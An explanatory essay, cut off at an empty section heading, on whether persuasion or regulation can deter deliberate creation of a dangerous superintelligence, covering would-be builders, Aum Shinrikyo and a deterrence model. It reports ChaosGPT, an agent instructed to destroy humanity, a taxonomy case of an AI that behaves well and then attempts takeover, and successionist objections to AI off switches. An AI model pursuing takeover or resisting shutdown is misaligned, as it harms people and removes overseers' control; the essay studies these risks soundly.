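# Can the Deliberate Creation of a Dangerous Superintelligence Be Deterred by Persuasion or Regulation?

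## What is the claim that deliberate creation cannot be prevented, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Most writers who fear it are worried about an accident, in which a company or government builds a powerful system for an ordinary purpose, gets the system's goals slightly wrong and loses control of it. A smaller group has asked what happens if somebody knowingly builds a dangerous system. Some of them think that neither persuasion nor law will stop such a builder. If they are right, treaties, criminal statutes and public campaigns restrain only people who were already careful, and safety has to come from other measures, such as physical control over computing hardware.

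### The terms

"Superintelligence" has no agreed technical meaning. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note that most accounts describe it informally, for instance as a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at any intellectual activity. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets a lower bar, requiring performance at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Much of the older literature uses the term AGI and treats superintelligence as something that might quickly follow.

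Someone creates a dangerous superintelligence deliberately if they want it to cause harm, as a doomsday cult would, or if they knowingly accept a large risk of harm to achieve another goal, such as winning a war. A builder who sincerely believes the system will be safe does not create a danger deliberately in this sense, even if the result is disastrous, though such builders also matter to the debate.

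Societies discourage unwanted acts in several ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, as when drivers slow down to avoid an expensive speeding ticket. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, a heavy bicycle lock makes most thieves move on without threatening them. Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants without any threat, as when a doctor talks a patient into giving up cigarettes. A norm is a shared expectation that makes an act shameful or unthinkable, whether or not a law forbids it. Few dinner guests, for instance, read their host's private letters.

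Regulation means rules that a public authority makes and enforces, such as a hygiene code for restaurants. It can work in several ways at once. An inspector can fine the owner (punishment) or close the kitchen before anyone falls ill (denial), and over the years cooks come to find a dirty kitchen disgraceful (a norm). The claim that regulation cannot stop a determined builder may therefore be true of one method and false of another. For example, a fine won't deter somebody who hopes the world will end, but a locked door may still stop them.

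### From Butler to Joy and his critics

The claim goes back to *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler published in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants had, that people were creating their own successors, and that the machines' supremacy was only a matter of time. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that any objection that this was impossible would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

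Butler's version has no villains. The machines treat people about as kindly as people treat their horses, and prevention fails because everyone depends on machines and nobody really wants to stop. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler imagined a milder rule, under which a people destroy only the machines invented after a certain date.

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the malicious builder into the debate. His essay for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large undertakings. Joy argued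 that the newer technologies would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, and that a small act could do enormous damage because the products could copy themselves. He foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", such as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

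Joy called for relinquishment rather than concluding that prevention was hopeless. He wanted humanity to give up developing the most dangerous technologies and to limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 conventions against biological and chemical weapons. Scientists would adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and report violations, and inspectors would check computer networks as well as laboratories, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

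An oath would not stop someone like Kaczynski, but Joy's account of biological weapons suggests that it doesn't have to. He says the United States gave up germ weapons because they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research might have ended up arming terrorists. Persuading the people who can invent such a weapon not to do so also keeps it from those who can only copy it. Much of the later argument depends on whether AI is also hard to create but easy to copy.

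Joy's best-known critics did not deny the danger. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, answered that banning whole fields would deprive the sick of cures and drive the work underground, leaving all the expertise with the least responsible people, including terrorists. Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers forgo specific things, such as tiny machines able to copy themselves in the wild, while regulators, police surveillance and technical defenses deal with the rest. He found some reassurance in how defenders have largely kept computer viruses in check. The comparison applies poorly to superintelligence, because virus defenders have had many small failures to learn from. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, argued that technological prophecy suffers from tunnel vision, because a forecaster who leaves out the surrounding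 society will see the technology's path as unavoidable.

James Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed that the threat was real but held that moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented" (*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, 2007). He argued that states will not give up the technologies' peaceful uses, and that a complete ban would also halt work on the vaccines and other defenses that people would need against anyone who broke it. He pointed out that the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its program. Hughes wanted global agencies with powers of surveillance and inspection, backed by sanctions and, if necessary, military force.

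Hughes conceded that small laboratories are easy to hide. He also thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant for AI, so monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's information infrastructure. He wrote before the leading AI systems came to depend on huge data centers, which are much easier to find than a laptop.

Sotala and Yampolskiy brought these arguments together. They were writing mainly about systems that do harm against their owners' wishes, but several of their points apply with more force to owners who intend harm. They argue that a proposal has to ensure that most or nearly all AGIs, not just some, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Regulation has to be global, because a single uncooperative nation might cause a catastrophe. Nobody has found a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, which makes a rule hard to write. A rule may also fail if developers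 follow its letter but privately consider it a nuisance, so regulation depends on persuasion even among developers who obey the law.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are less pessimistic about secret development than some of the writers they survey. Several of these writers argued that a country could develop AGI unnoticed far more easily than a nuclear weapon. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that frontier research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. They report a similar split over computer hardware. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued that regulators could easily target the small number of expensive factories that make advanced chips. The programmer Anthony Berglas had proposed outlawing more powerful processors, but later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively or otherwise prevent AGI.

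They themselves dismissed relinquishment because they knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology. They supported regulation but admitted that the economic and military value of AGI, and the difficulty of checking compliance, could lead to unstoppable arms races.

### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, soon turned to the deliberate case. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by stage. The cause can be external, such as someone's intent, someone's mistake or the environment, or internal, when a system that modifies itself becomes dangerous independently. The stage is either before or after the system is deployed.

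| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Designers build a system to do harm, or an insider sabotages a safe one | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system, so that it promotes cancer instead of curing it |
| By mistake | Programmers leave bugs in the code or give the system badly chosen goals | The system misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
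| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system behaves well for years, then tries to take over |

Yampolskiy calls AI "made malevolent on purpose" both the most dangerous type and the most difficult to defend against, because a malicious designer can also build in every fault from the other rows. This shows that the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accident. It doesn't show how often anyone would build one, and Yampolskiy gives no estimate. The top row also includes military drones, cyberweapons and software for committing crimes, none of which has to be superintelligent. A developer who knowingly gambles on a system that may escape control creates the danger deliberately in the sense given above, but fits the "mistake" row about as well.

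Yampolskiy made two statements about prevention that are easily confused. The first is that little could be done against deliberately created dangers once AI is widespread. He allows one possible exception, a benevolent superintelligence that arrives early and suppresses the others, but thinks this is very likely to fail. The second is that "very little could be done" to prevent malevolent AI "until the purposeful creation of malevolent AI is recognized as a crime".

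The second statement is much weaker than the claim that law is useless. It makes criminalization a necessary step and leaves open how much that step would achieve. Criminalization might help even against people who do not fear prison, because it would give police grounds to investigate and arrest a builder before the system is finished. Yampolskiy also saw a problem in drafting such a law, since lawmakers would have to distinguish malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon, which armies want.

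Two papers extended the argument in 2016. In one of them, *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) listed eleven kinds of people and organizations that might attempt to create malevolent AI, from militaries and would-be monopolists to doomsday cults. They thought it reasonable to assume that at least one government would stay outside any treaty. But they also judged that a board of experts reviewing research proposals would at least slow the creation of an uncontrolled AGI.

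Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that every security system eventually fails. When ordinary software fails, the damage is moderate and the defenders try again, but one failure of a superintelligent system may leave no chance of recovery. They also observed that millennia of laws, punishment, religion and education have not made human beings safe. But they wrote that people kill, steal and cheat "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with". If that is so, enforcement that lets people get away with less should reduce the harm.

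### The claim as four premises

None of these works lays the claim out as a formal argument, but its parts fit together as four premises:

1. Some actors want to build a harmful superintelligence, or will accept the harm.
2. Neither argument nor threat moves them.
3. They will get the means.
4. One success is enough.

These premises would imply that persuasion and regulation cannot prevent the deliberate creation of a dangerous superintelligence. Joy supplied most of the first and third premises but rejected the conclusion, and the fourth comes from the work on security failures. The second has the weakest support. It fits what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. It fits the corporations and governments on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list much less well, because they have a great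 deal to lose. The argument also requires the same actors to satisfy the first three premises. The conclusion would not follow from the existence of a cult that cannot be deterred but cannot get the computers, or of a state that has the computers but fears retaliation.

The fourth premise does the most to make the claim seem unanswerable, and a simple calculation shows how much support it gives. If *n* actors each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding in any given year, the chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With invented figures of 100 actors and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10% in the first year and about 86% over twenty years. If some mixture of law, persuasion and restricted access cut each actor's yearly chance to a tenth of its original value, the twenty-year figure would fall to about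 18%.

The modest version of the claim, that no measure brings the risk to zero, is hard to dispute. The ambitious version, that no measure lowers the risk much, requires the second and third premises to hold in nearly their strongest form. The following sections test each premise, starting with who would want to build such a system.

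## Who would want to build one, and how many are there?

Writers on human extinction have studied dangerous technologies much more closely than the people who might use them. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) tried to fill this gap in *Agential Risks*, which begins by comparing two imaginary worlds. One has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are almost never violent. The other has only one such technology but a warlike population. The warlike world is much more likely to destroy itself, though it would seem the safer of the two to anyone who counted only the technologies.

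The people who might build a dangerous superintelligence also differ in what they want, and therefore in what might stop them.

| Builder | Aim | Resources | What could move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want humanity dead | Extinction or the collapse of civilization | Usually few, apart from rare cults and insiders | Hardly any threat or argument, though obstacles still slow them down |
| Successionists | An AI that takes over from humanity | Skills, jobs and money in the AI industry | Doubts about whether the AI deserves to take over; laws, since they have careers to lose |
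| States and firms after decisive power | A lead that rivals cannot close | The largest of any group | Retaliation, lost markets, or proof that rivals have stopped too |
| Extortionists | Money or concessions | Unknown | A bargain, or a high chance of capture |
| Builders who think the danger unreal | A useful product or a discovery | Those of the AI industry | Evidence, and rules that bind their competitors as well |

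A real builder may fit several rows of the table. For example, a firm that wants to beat its rivals may employ successionists. Builders who do not believe the danger is real do not create a dangerous superintelligence deliberately, but they may well outnumber everyone else in the table.

### People who want humanity dead

Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. To choose extinction, a person would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die, and very few people meet both conditions. States want to survive, and political terrorists want to change the world rather than kill everyone in it. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he hopes will outlive him. Someone who only wants to wreck civilization doesn't have to meet either condition. Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society rather than the human species, and Torres thinks he would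 probably have pressed a button that ended industrial society.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes three belief systems that could lead a group to seek such a disaster. Some sects believe that a corrupt world must perish to make room for a better one. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A strict form of negative utilitarianism, which holds that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, could make ending all human life seem kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted this last view.

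Superintelligence would be poorly suited to some of these groups' goals. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off a global war and causing extinction. Most of these would leave survivors, and many groups expect to be among them. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. A superintelligence that nobody controls might kill the revolutionaries too and make the planet uninhabitable.

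In 2016, Torres knew of no notable group that was both suicidal and set on killing everyone. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 expected to board an alien spacecraft and did not attack anyone else.

Lone individuals have more varied motives, and Torres suspects that they are the largest pool of potential destroyers. The teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 meant to kill hundreds of people, and then killed themselves. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of possible builders includes depressed people who might attempt suicide by AI and psychopaths who want a place in history. But Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that causing harm on this scale is much harder for one person than for a group, and that the members of a group usually have to share a motive. Recruiting fifty engineers who all wanted to kill everyone would be hard, especially in secret.

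The best-known attempt to give an AI system this goal was a stunt called ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's language models work through a task in several steps, and instructed it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but did no known harm. The episode is poor evidence of how many people really want an AI with this goal, because the user needed little skill and may have been joking.

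### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better test, because it had the intent, a lot of money and some trained scientists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed leading members, including some on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the cult's weapons programs and the difficulties it ran into. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, explains what the case means for later groups.

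Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

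The cult's violence grew gradually. When a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave the cult. Later they murdered a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation changed the cult's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting one.

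About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes. The head of the biological program had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult pursued fantasies alongside real weapons. Members visited Nikola Tesla's archive to look for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear bombs. It also bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

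Between 1990 and 1993 Aum repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax from trucks and the roof of one of its buildings. Its targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody, and even members who accidentally breathed in the material reported no illness.

The cult, which wanted to set off the end of the world, had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, but after five years of work it had killed about twenty people with it. An attack in Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman count 13 deaths from that attack, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* counts 12 and adds that about 6,000 people sought medical attention.

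Bleek thinks Aum's biological program most likely failed because the cult never obtained a suitably dangerous organism. He thinks it would probably have failed later even with one. Danzig attributed much of the failure to inexperience. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said biological weapons take "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's leaders also had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical problems.

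Secrecy made Aum's work harder. The cult avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, apparently because investigators might have traced the purchase. In the fall of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The law did not change what Aum wanted, but fear of discovery still slowed it down and kept it from getting better materials. But Bleek notes that the cult grew bolder each time it got away with something. When neighbors complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

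Aum was unusually clumsy, and a more competent group might do better. It is also unclear how far Aum's difficulties would apply to AI. Its lack of experience held it back because it had to make its weapons itself, but inexperience would matter much less to a group that could steal or download a finished AI system.

Al-Qaeda had more limited aims than Aum but also wanted weapons of mass destruction. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden discussed nuclear weapons with two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, though al-Qaeda never came close to building one. Bostrom judges in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that both groups would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if they had obtained them. Al-Qaeda still fails Torres's button test, because it wanted humanity to live under its rule.

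### Successionists

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. They have little in common with Aum. Most of them bear people no ill will, they argue for their view in public, and some are prominent in AI research.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, gave an early version of the case in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. He expected people to become able to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence, and predicted a terrible war over whether to build them. "Terrans" would want to ban them to protect humanity. "Cosmists" would regard building them as the most important thing humans could ever do, and would think it tragic to leave the universe to creatures as limited as us. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, although he accepted that artilects might exterminate humanity.

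Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, in 2025, holds a gentler view that is partly a prediction. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, he argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power.

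The rest is a moral argument. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk, Sutton (2026) said that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and prefer decentralized cooperation to centralized control based on fear. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He has also compared them to children, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch. A *Wall Street Journal* writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. His answer, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

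Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

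If the successor has to be worthy, some superintelligences would not qualify. *Should The Future Be Human?* considers what might make the difference, including whether the machines are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals, and whether they would care about art and philosophy. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics because it helps make paperclips, but it might have no use for music. A successionist who accepts conditions like these has reason to oppose a reckless project that might produce an unconscious machine.

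Critics doubt that anyone can say what would make a successor better. If complexity is what matters, for example, the ideal universe might be random noise. Successionists can answer that people 10,000 years from now may also be very different from us, and we don't usually see that as a reason to prevent them from existing. But our descendants would not have to kill us to take our place. Also, nobody has authorized AI developers to make this choice for eight billion people. Qureshi reports the related worry that the personal beliefs of the few people who can build the most advanced AI carry great weight in decisions that may affect all of civilization.

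Another critique, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that the idea appeals to people who build AI because they feel a painful tension between their work and its possible results. This draws them to stories in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Some tell themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to get there first, and a few become successionists. This doesn't show that successionism is wrong, since people can reach a true belief for bad reasons. But if the explanation is right, the view should become more common as superintelligence gets closer, especially among those best able to build it.

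Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label is too narrow. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to replace our species, as long as they are transformed versions of themselves, for instance with minds uploaded to computers. Counting them would make the group much larger. However, someone who hopes to upload their own mind does not necessarily accept the death of everyone who doesn't want to upload theirs.

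Sutton's prediction isn't independent proof that regulation must fail, because his argument assumes that no authority can act for humanity as a whole. That assumption would be in doubt if the main AI powers agreed on limits and enforced them. Successionists with jobs, reputations and companies would also have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Sutton, for example, works both at his university and at Keen Technologies, a company that aims to build AGI. A successionist in his position may lobby against a ban but still obey it.

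### States, firms and extortionists

States and firms that seek decisive power need no unusual beliefs to want to build a dangerous superintelligence. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that let a few destructive people do great harm from those that give powerful actors with ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival, a reason to cause it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American bomb laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated it would not. Bostrom thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead even if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life and resolving the question would have taken ten more years, because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

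A government or company in that position does not want the disaster, and it would have less reason to hurry if it were sure its rivals had stopped. There are also few such governments and companies. Bostrom therefore thinks that making even a handful of powerful states more peaceful could help a great deal, and would be easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

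Some builders accept a bad outcome because they think nobody can prevent it. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a leading AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. He told her this was not his "preferred outcome", but he saw no way to stop it and thought it was better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found such views common there. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, thinks this attitude serves the companies. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his argument that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they "stop asking whether it should be built". A credible pause might change resigned builders' minds more easily than a moral argument, because they already dislike the outcome they expect.

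Extortionists are the most speculative group. Bostrom lists extortion among the reasons someone might destroy a city if it were easy. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a classification of those who might threaten human existence, treats "doomsday blackmail" as conceivable but not yet practiced. Superintelligence would be an awkward tool for extortion, because an extortionist has to survive to collect the money and be able to call off the threat, but may lose control of a superintelligence once it exists. A threat to build or release one might still work if a government believed it. Extortionists want something that others can grant or withhold, so they have reason to bargain and to fear arrest.

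### Builders who think the danger unreal

Pistono and Yampolskiy also list "AI Risk Deniers", who might ignore precautions to prove that AI is safe. Most people who doubt the danger, though, simply see no good reason to stop useful work. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in a survey that asked about extinction. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey emphasized "baseless speculation" without naming a mechanism, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned.

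Van Erven's objection is reasonable up to a point, because vague questions do produce vague answers. It also suggests that a specific account of how the harm would happen, or a demonstration, might change a skeptic's mind. A criminal law against malevolent AI would have little effect on sincere skeptics, who would assume it applied to somebody else. Safety rules binding on every developer would apply to them whatever they believe.

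Torres thinks far more people might cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. If that is true of AI, measures that slow every developer may prevent more harm than measures aimed only at malicious ones.

### How many people are there in each group?

Bostrom writes that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to "an undeterrable apocalyptic residual". In a world of about 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000. He offers no data for the figure. He argues that people vary so much that for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of them will choose it. The motives he lists include hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

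People vary so much that the number is probably above zero, but that variety doesn't make a number in the thousands likely. Kallenborn and Ackerman reason similarly and conclude only that "at least a handful" of people will want to exterminate humanity. A handful would be roughly one person in a billion. Neither this estimate nor Bostrom's is based on a count, and they differ partly because Bostrom was thinking of people who would destroy a city, who must be more common than people who would destroy everyone.

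The record of past plots suggests that serious attempts are rare. Bleek knows of only two efforts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by several senior American politicians and political scientists that a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would happen within five or ten years. Some 25 years after Aum's attacks, terrorists had not carried out anything on the scale they predicted.

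This evidence covers only attempts, so it may miss people who have the desire but lack the means. More of them might try if the means became easy to get. Bostrom adds that a first successful attack would make the idea more widely known, which could inspire others. Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that life under totalitarian rule drives some people to hate humanity, so political reform and deradicalization could reduce their number. His main illustration comes from a novel, so this remains a hypothesis.

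People who want mass destruction have so far rarely been able to cause it. Those with the necessary skills are a small minority, and most of them have good jobs and families. Someone with both the skills and the wish still needs money and helpers, and has to keep the helpers quiet. Suppose that 10,000 people could do serious work on the most advanced AI systems, and that one person in a million wants humanity dead. If wanting this is unrelated to working in AI, the chance that even one of the 10,000 wants it is about 1%.

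That reassurance does not apply to successionists, because people tend to adopt the view through thinking about AI or working on it. If 1% of the same 10,000 people were successionists, that would be 100 people, many of whom would already have access to the necessary computers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold such beliefs but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. According to the same article, Google cofounder Larry Page reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a party in 2015.

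In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", apparently meaning humanity. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacing people, though Musk didn't say in it what should happen to humanity afterwards.

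No published survey seems to have directly measured how many AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity. Online discussions put the share at 5 to 10% of AI developers, but these figures appear to be guesses. Existing surveys cover related questions. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* describes a poll of more than 2,700 AI researchers, a majority of whom saw a 5% chance that AI would threaten human existence. People who believe this may work on safety or on something harmless, so the figure does not measure willingness to take that risk.

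In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The people who ran the survey complained that the wide range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Statements by Page, Musk or Sutton are therefore a poor guide to what most researchers think, although the views of a few powerful people may affect what gets built more than the average view does.

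Insiders are the most worrying exception to the rule that destructive people lack the means. Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing all 150 people on board, had access to the aircraft through his job. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise the same possibility for AI. Even if building superintelligence requires a huge data center, a radicalized computer scientist who already works in one might not need a terrorist group.

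They rate the overall chance that terrorists will cause an existential disaster as extremely low in the near to medium term. But they expect the danger from superintelligence to rise as soon as someone invents it, and to keep rising as more people learn how to reproduce it.

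## When does the threat of punishment stop someone?

A threat works only on someone who has more to lose by acting than by holding back. Simple algebra shows why the same law might stop a company and have no effect on a cult. It also shows that someone who doesn't fear punishment may still give up for other reasons.

### One builder's choice

Suppose a builder is deciding whether to start a forbidden project. Success would be worth *B* to the builder, and trying costs *c* in money and effort whatever happens. The authorities stop the project with probability *d* and impose a penalty worth *S*. If they don't stop it, it succeeds. Holding back is worth zero. On average, then, trying is worth

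(1 − *d*)*B* − *dS* − *c*

The builder will try only if this is above zero, which means that

*d* < (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *S*)

For example, if success is worth 100, the penalty is 10 and trying costs nothing, the limit is 100/110, or about 91%. The authorities would have to stop more than nine in ten such projects to make trying worse, on average, than not trying.

| Builder | *B* | *S* | *c* | Tries if the chance of failure is below |
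|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces a light penalty | 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Faces a heavy penalty | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Fears no penalty, but trying is costly | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Fears no penalty, and trying is free | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Wants success above almost everything | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 99% |

Someone whom no prison sentence would deter may still give up if the attempt is likely to fail. If success is worth 100 to them and trying takes 20 in money and time, they give up once the chance of failure reaches 80%, because they could use those resources for something else. This is deterrence by denial, and it requires no penalty. It doesn't work on people who would lose nothing by trying, or who want success so much that they would take any chance of it. The authorities may still catch these people, but strategists would call that defense rather than deterrence, because they still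 made the attempt.

Deterrence depends on how likely the builder thinks failure is. A safeguard that nobody knows about won't deter anyone, and an overconfident builder may go ahead even when failure is very likely.

The model also leaves out what the builder gets for holding back. *Deterring Terrorism*, by the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), describes deterrence as a kind of bargain, in which the threat to punish those who act comes with a promise to leave everyone else alone. Both have to be believable. If the police are going to jail an engineer for her past work whether or not she stops, she loses nothing more by continuing. A better offer can partly substitute for a heavier penalty. If the builder facing the light penalty has a lawful research job worth 30 and would lose it by trying, the limit drops from 91% to 64%.

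More force does not always help, because it can weaken the promise not to attack a side that holds back. Trager and Zagorcheva give the example of extra nuclear weapons in the Cold War. The extra weapons made retaliation more frightening, but they could also give their owner more reason to strike first, and the other side a reason to strike even sooner.

### Punishment after success may never come

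Most criminals who succeed still have to worry about the police afterwards. Suppose the police never interrupt burglaries but solve 60% of them later. A burglar who values the haul at 100 and counts the sentence as a loss of 200 would lose 20 on average, so the threat deters him. The builder of a superintelligence might escape punishment by succeeding, because a successful project could leave no government able to make an arrest. In that case, a builder facing the same penalty and the same detectives would keep the full 100 unless someone interrupted the project.

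Punishment therefore has to come before the system is finished. Failed attempts are a partial exception, because the courts can still punish a builder whose project falls short of superintelligence. But a law that only punishes people for releasing a harmful superintelligence would apply too late, when the courts could no longer punish the builder. The law would have to cover earlier steps, such as training a large system without permission.

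Trager and Zagorcheva make a similar point about terrorism, which they treat as a long process rather than a single act. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 11 attacks in Hamburg as early as 1996. Over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas, accommodation and flying lessons, and each step gave the authorities a chance to notice. Threats also work better early on, when the plotters don't yet know whether the plan will succeed, because even people willing to die for a plan that is sure to work may not want to risk everything on one that could fail.

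The model can include this uncertainty. If a project has a chance *r* of working when nobody interferes, the limit becomes (*rB* − *c*) / (*rB* + *S*). If that chance is one in ten, the builder facing the light penalty gives up when the risk of being caught reaches 50%, rather than 91%. With the heavy penalty, the builder gives up at about 9%.

Threats deter less as a project advances. Money already spent no longer counts in the decision, so a builder who fears no penalty and has paid 15 of the 20 will continue unless the chance of failure reaches 95%. Projects also become more likely to succeed as methods improve and spread, so a law that deters builders today may not deter them in ten years.

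### How the number of builders changes the odds

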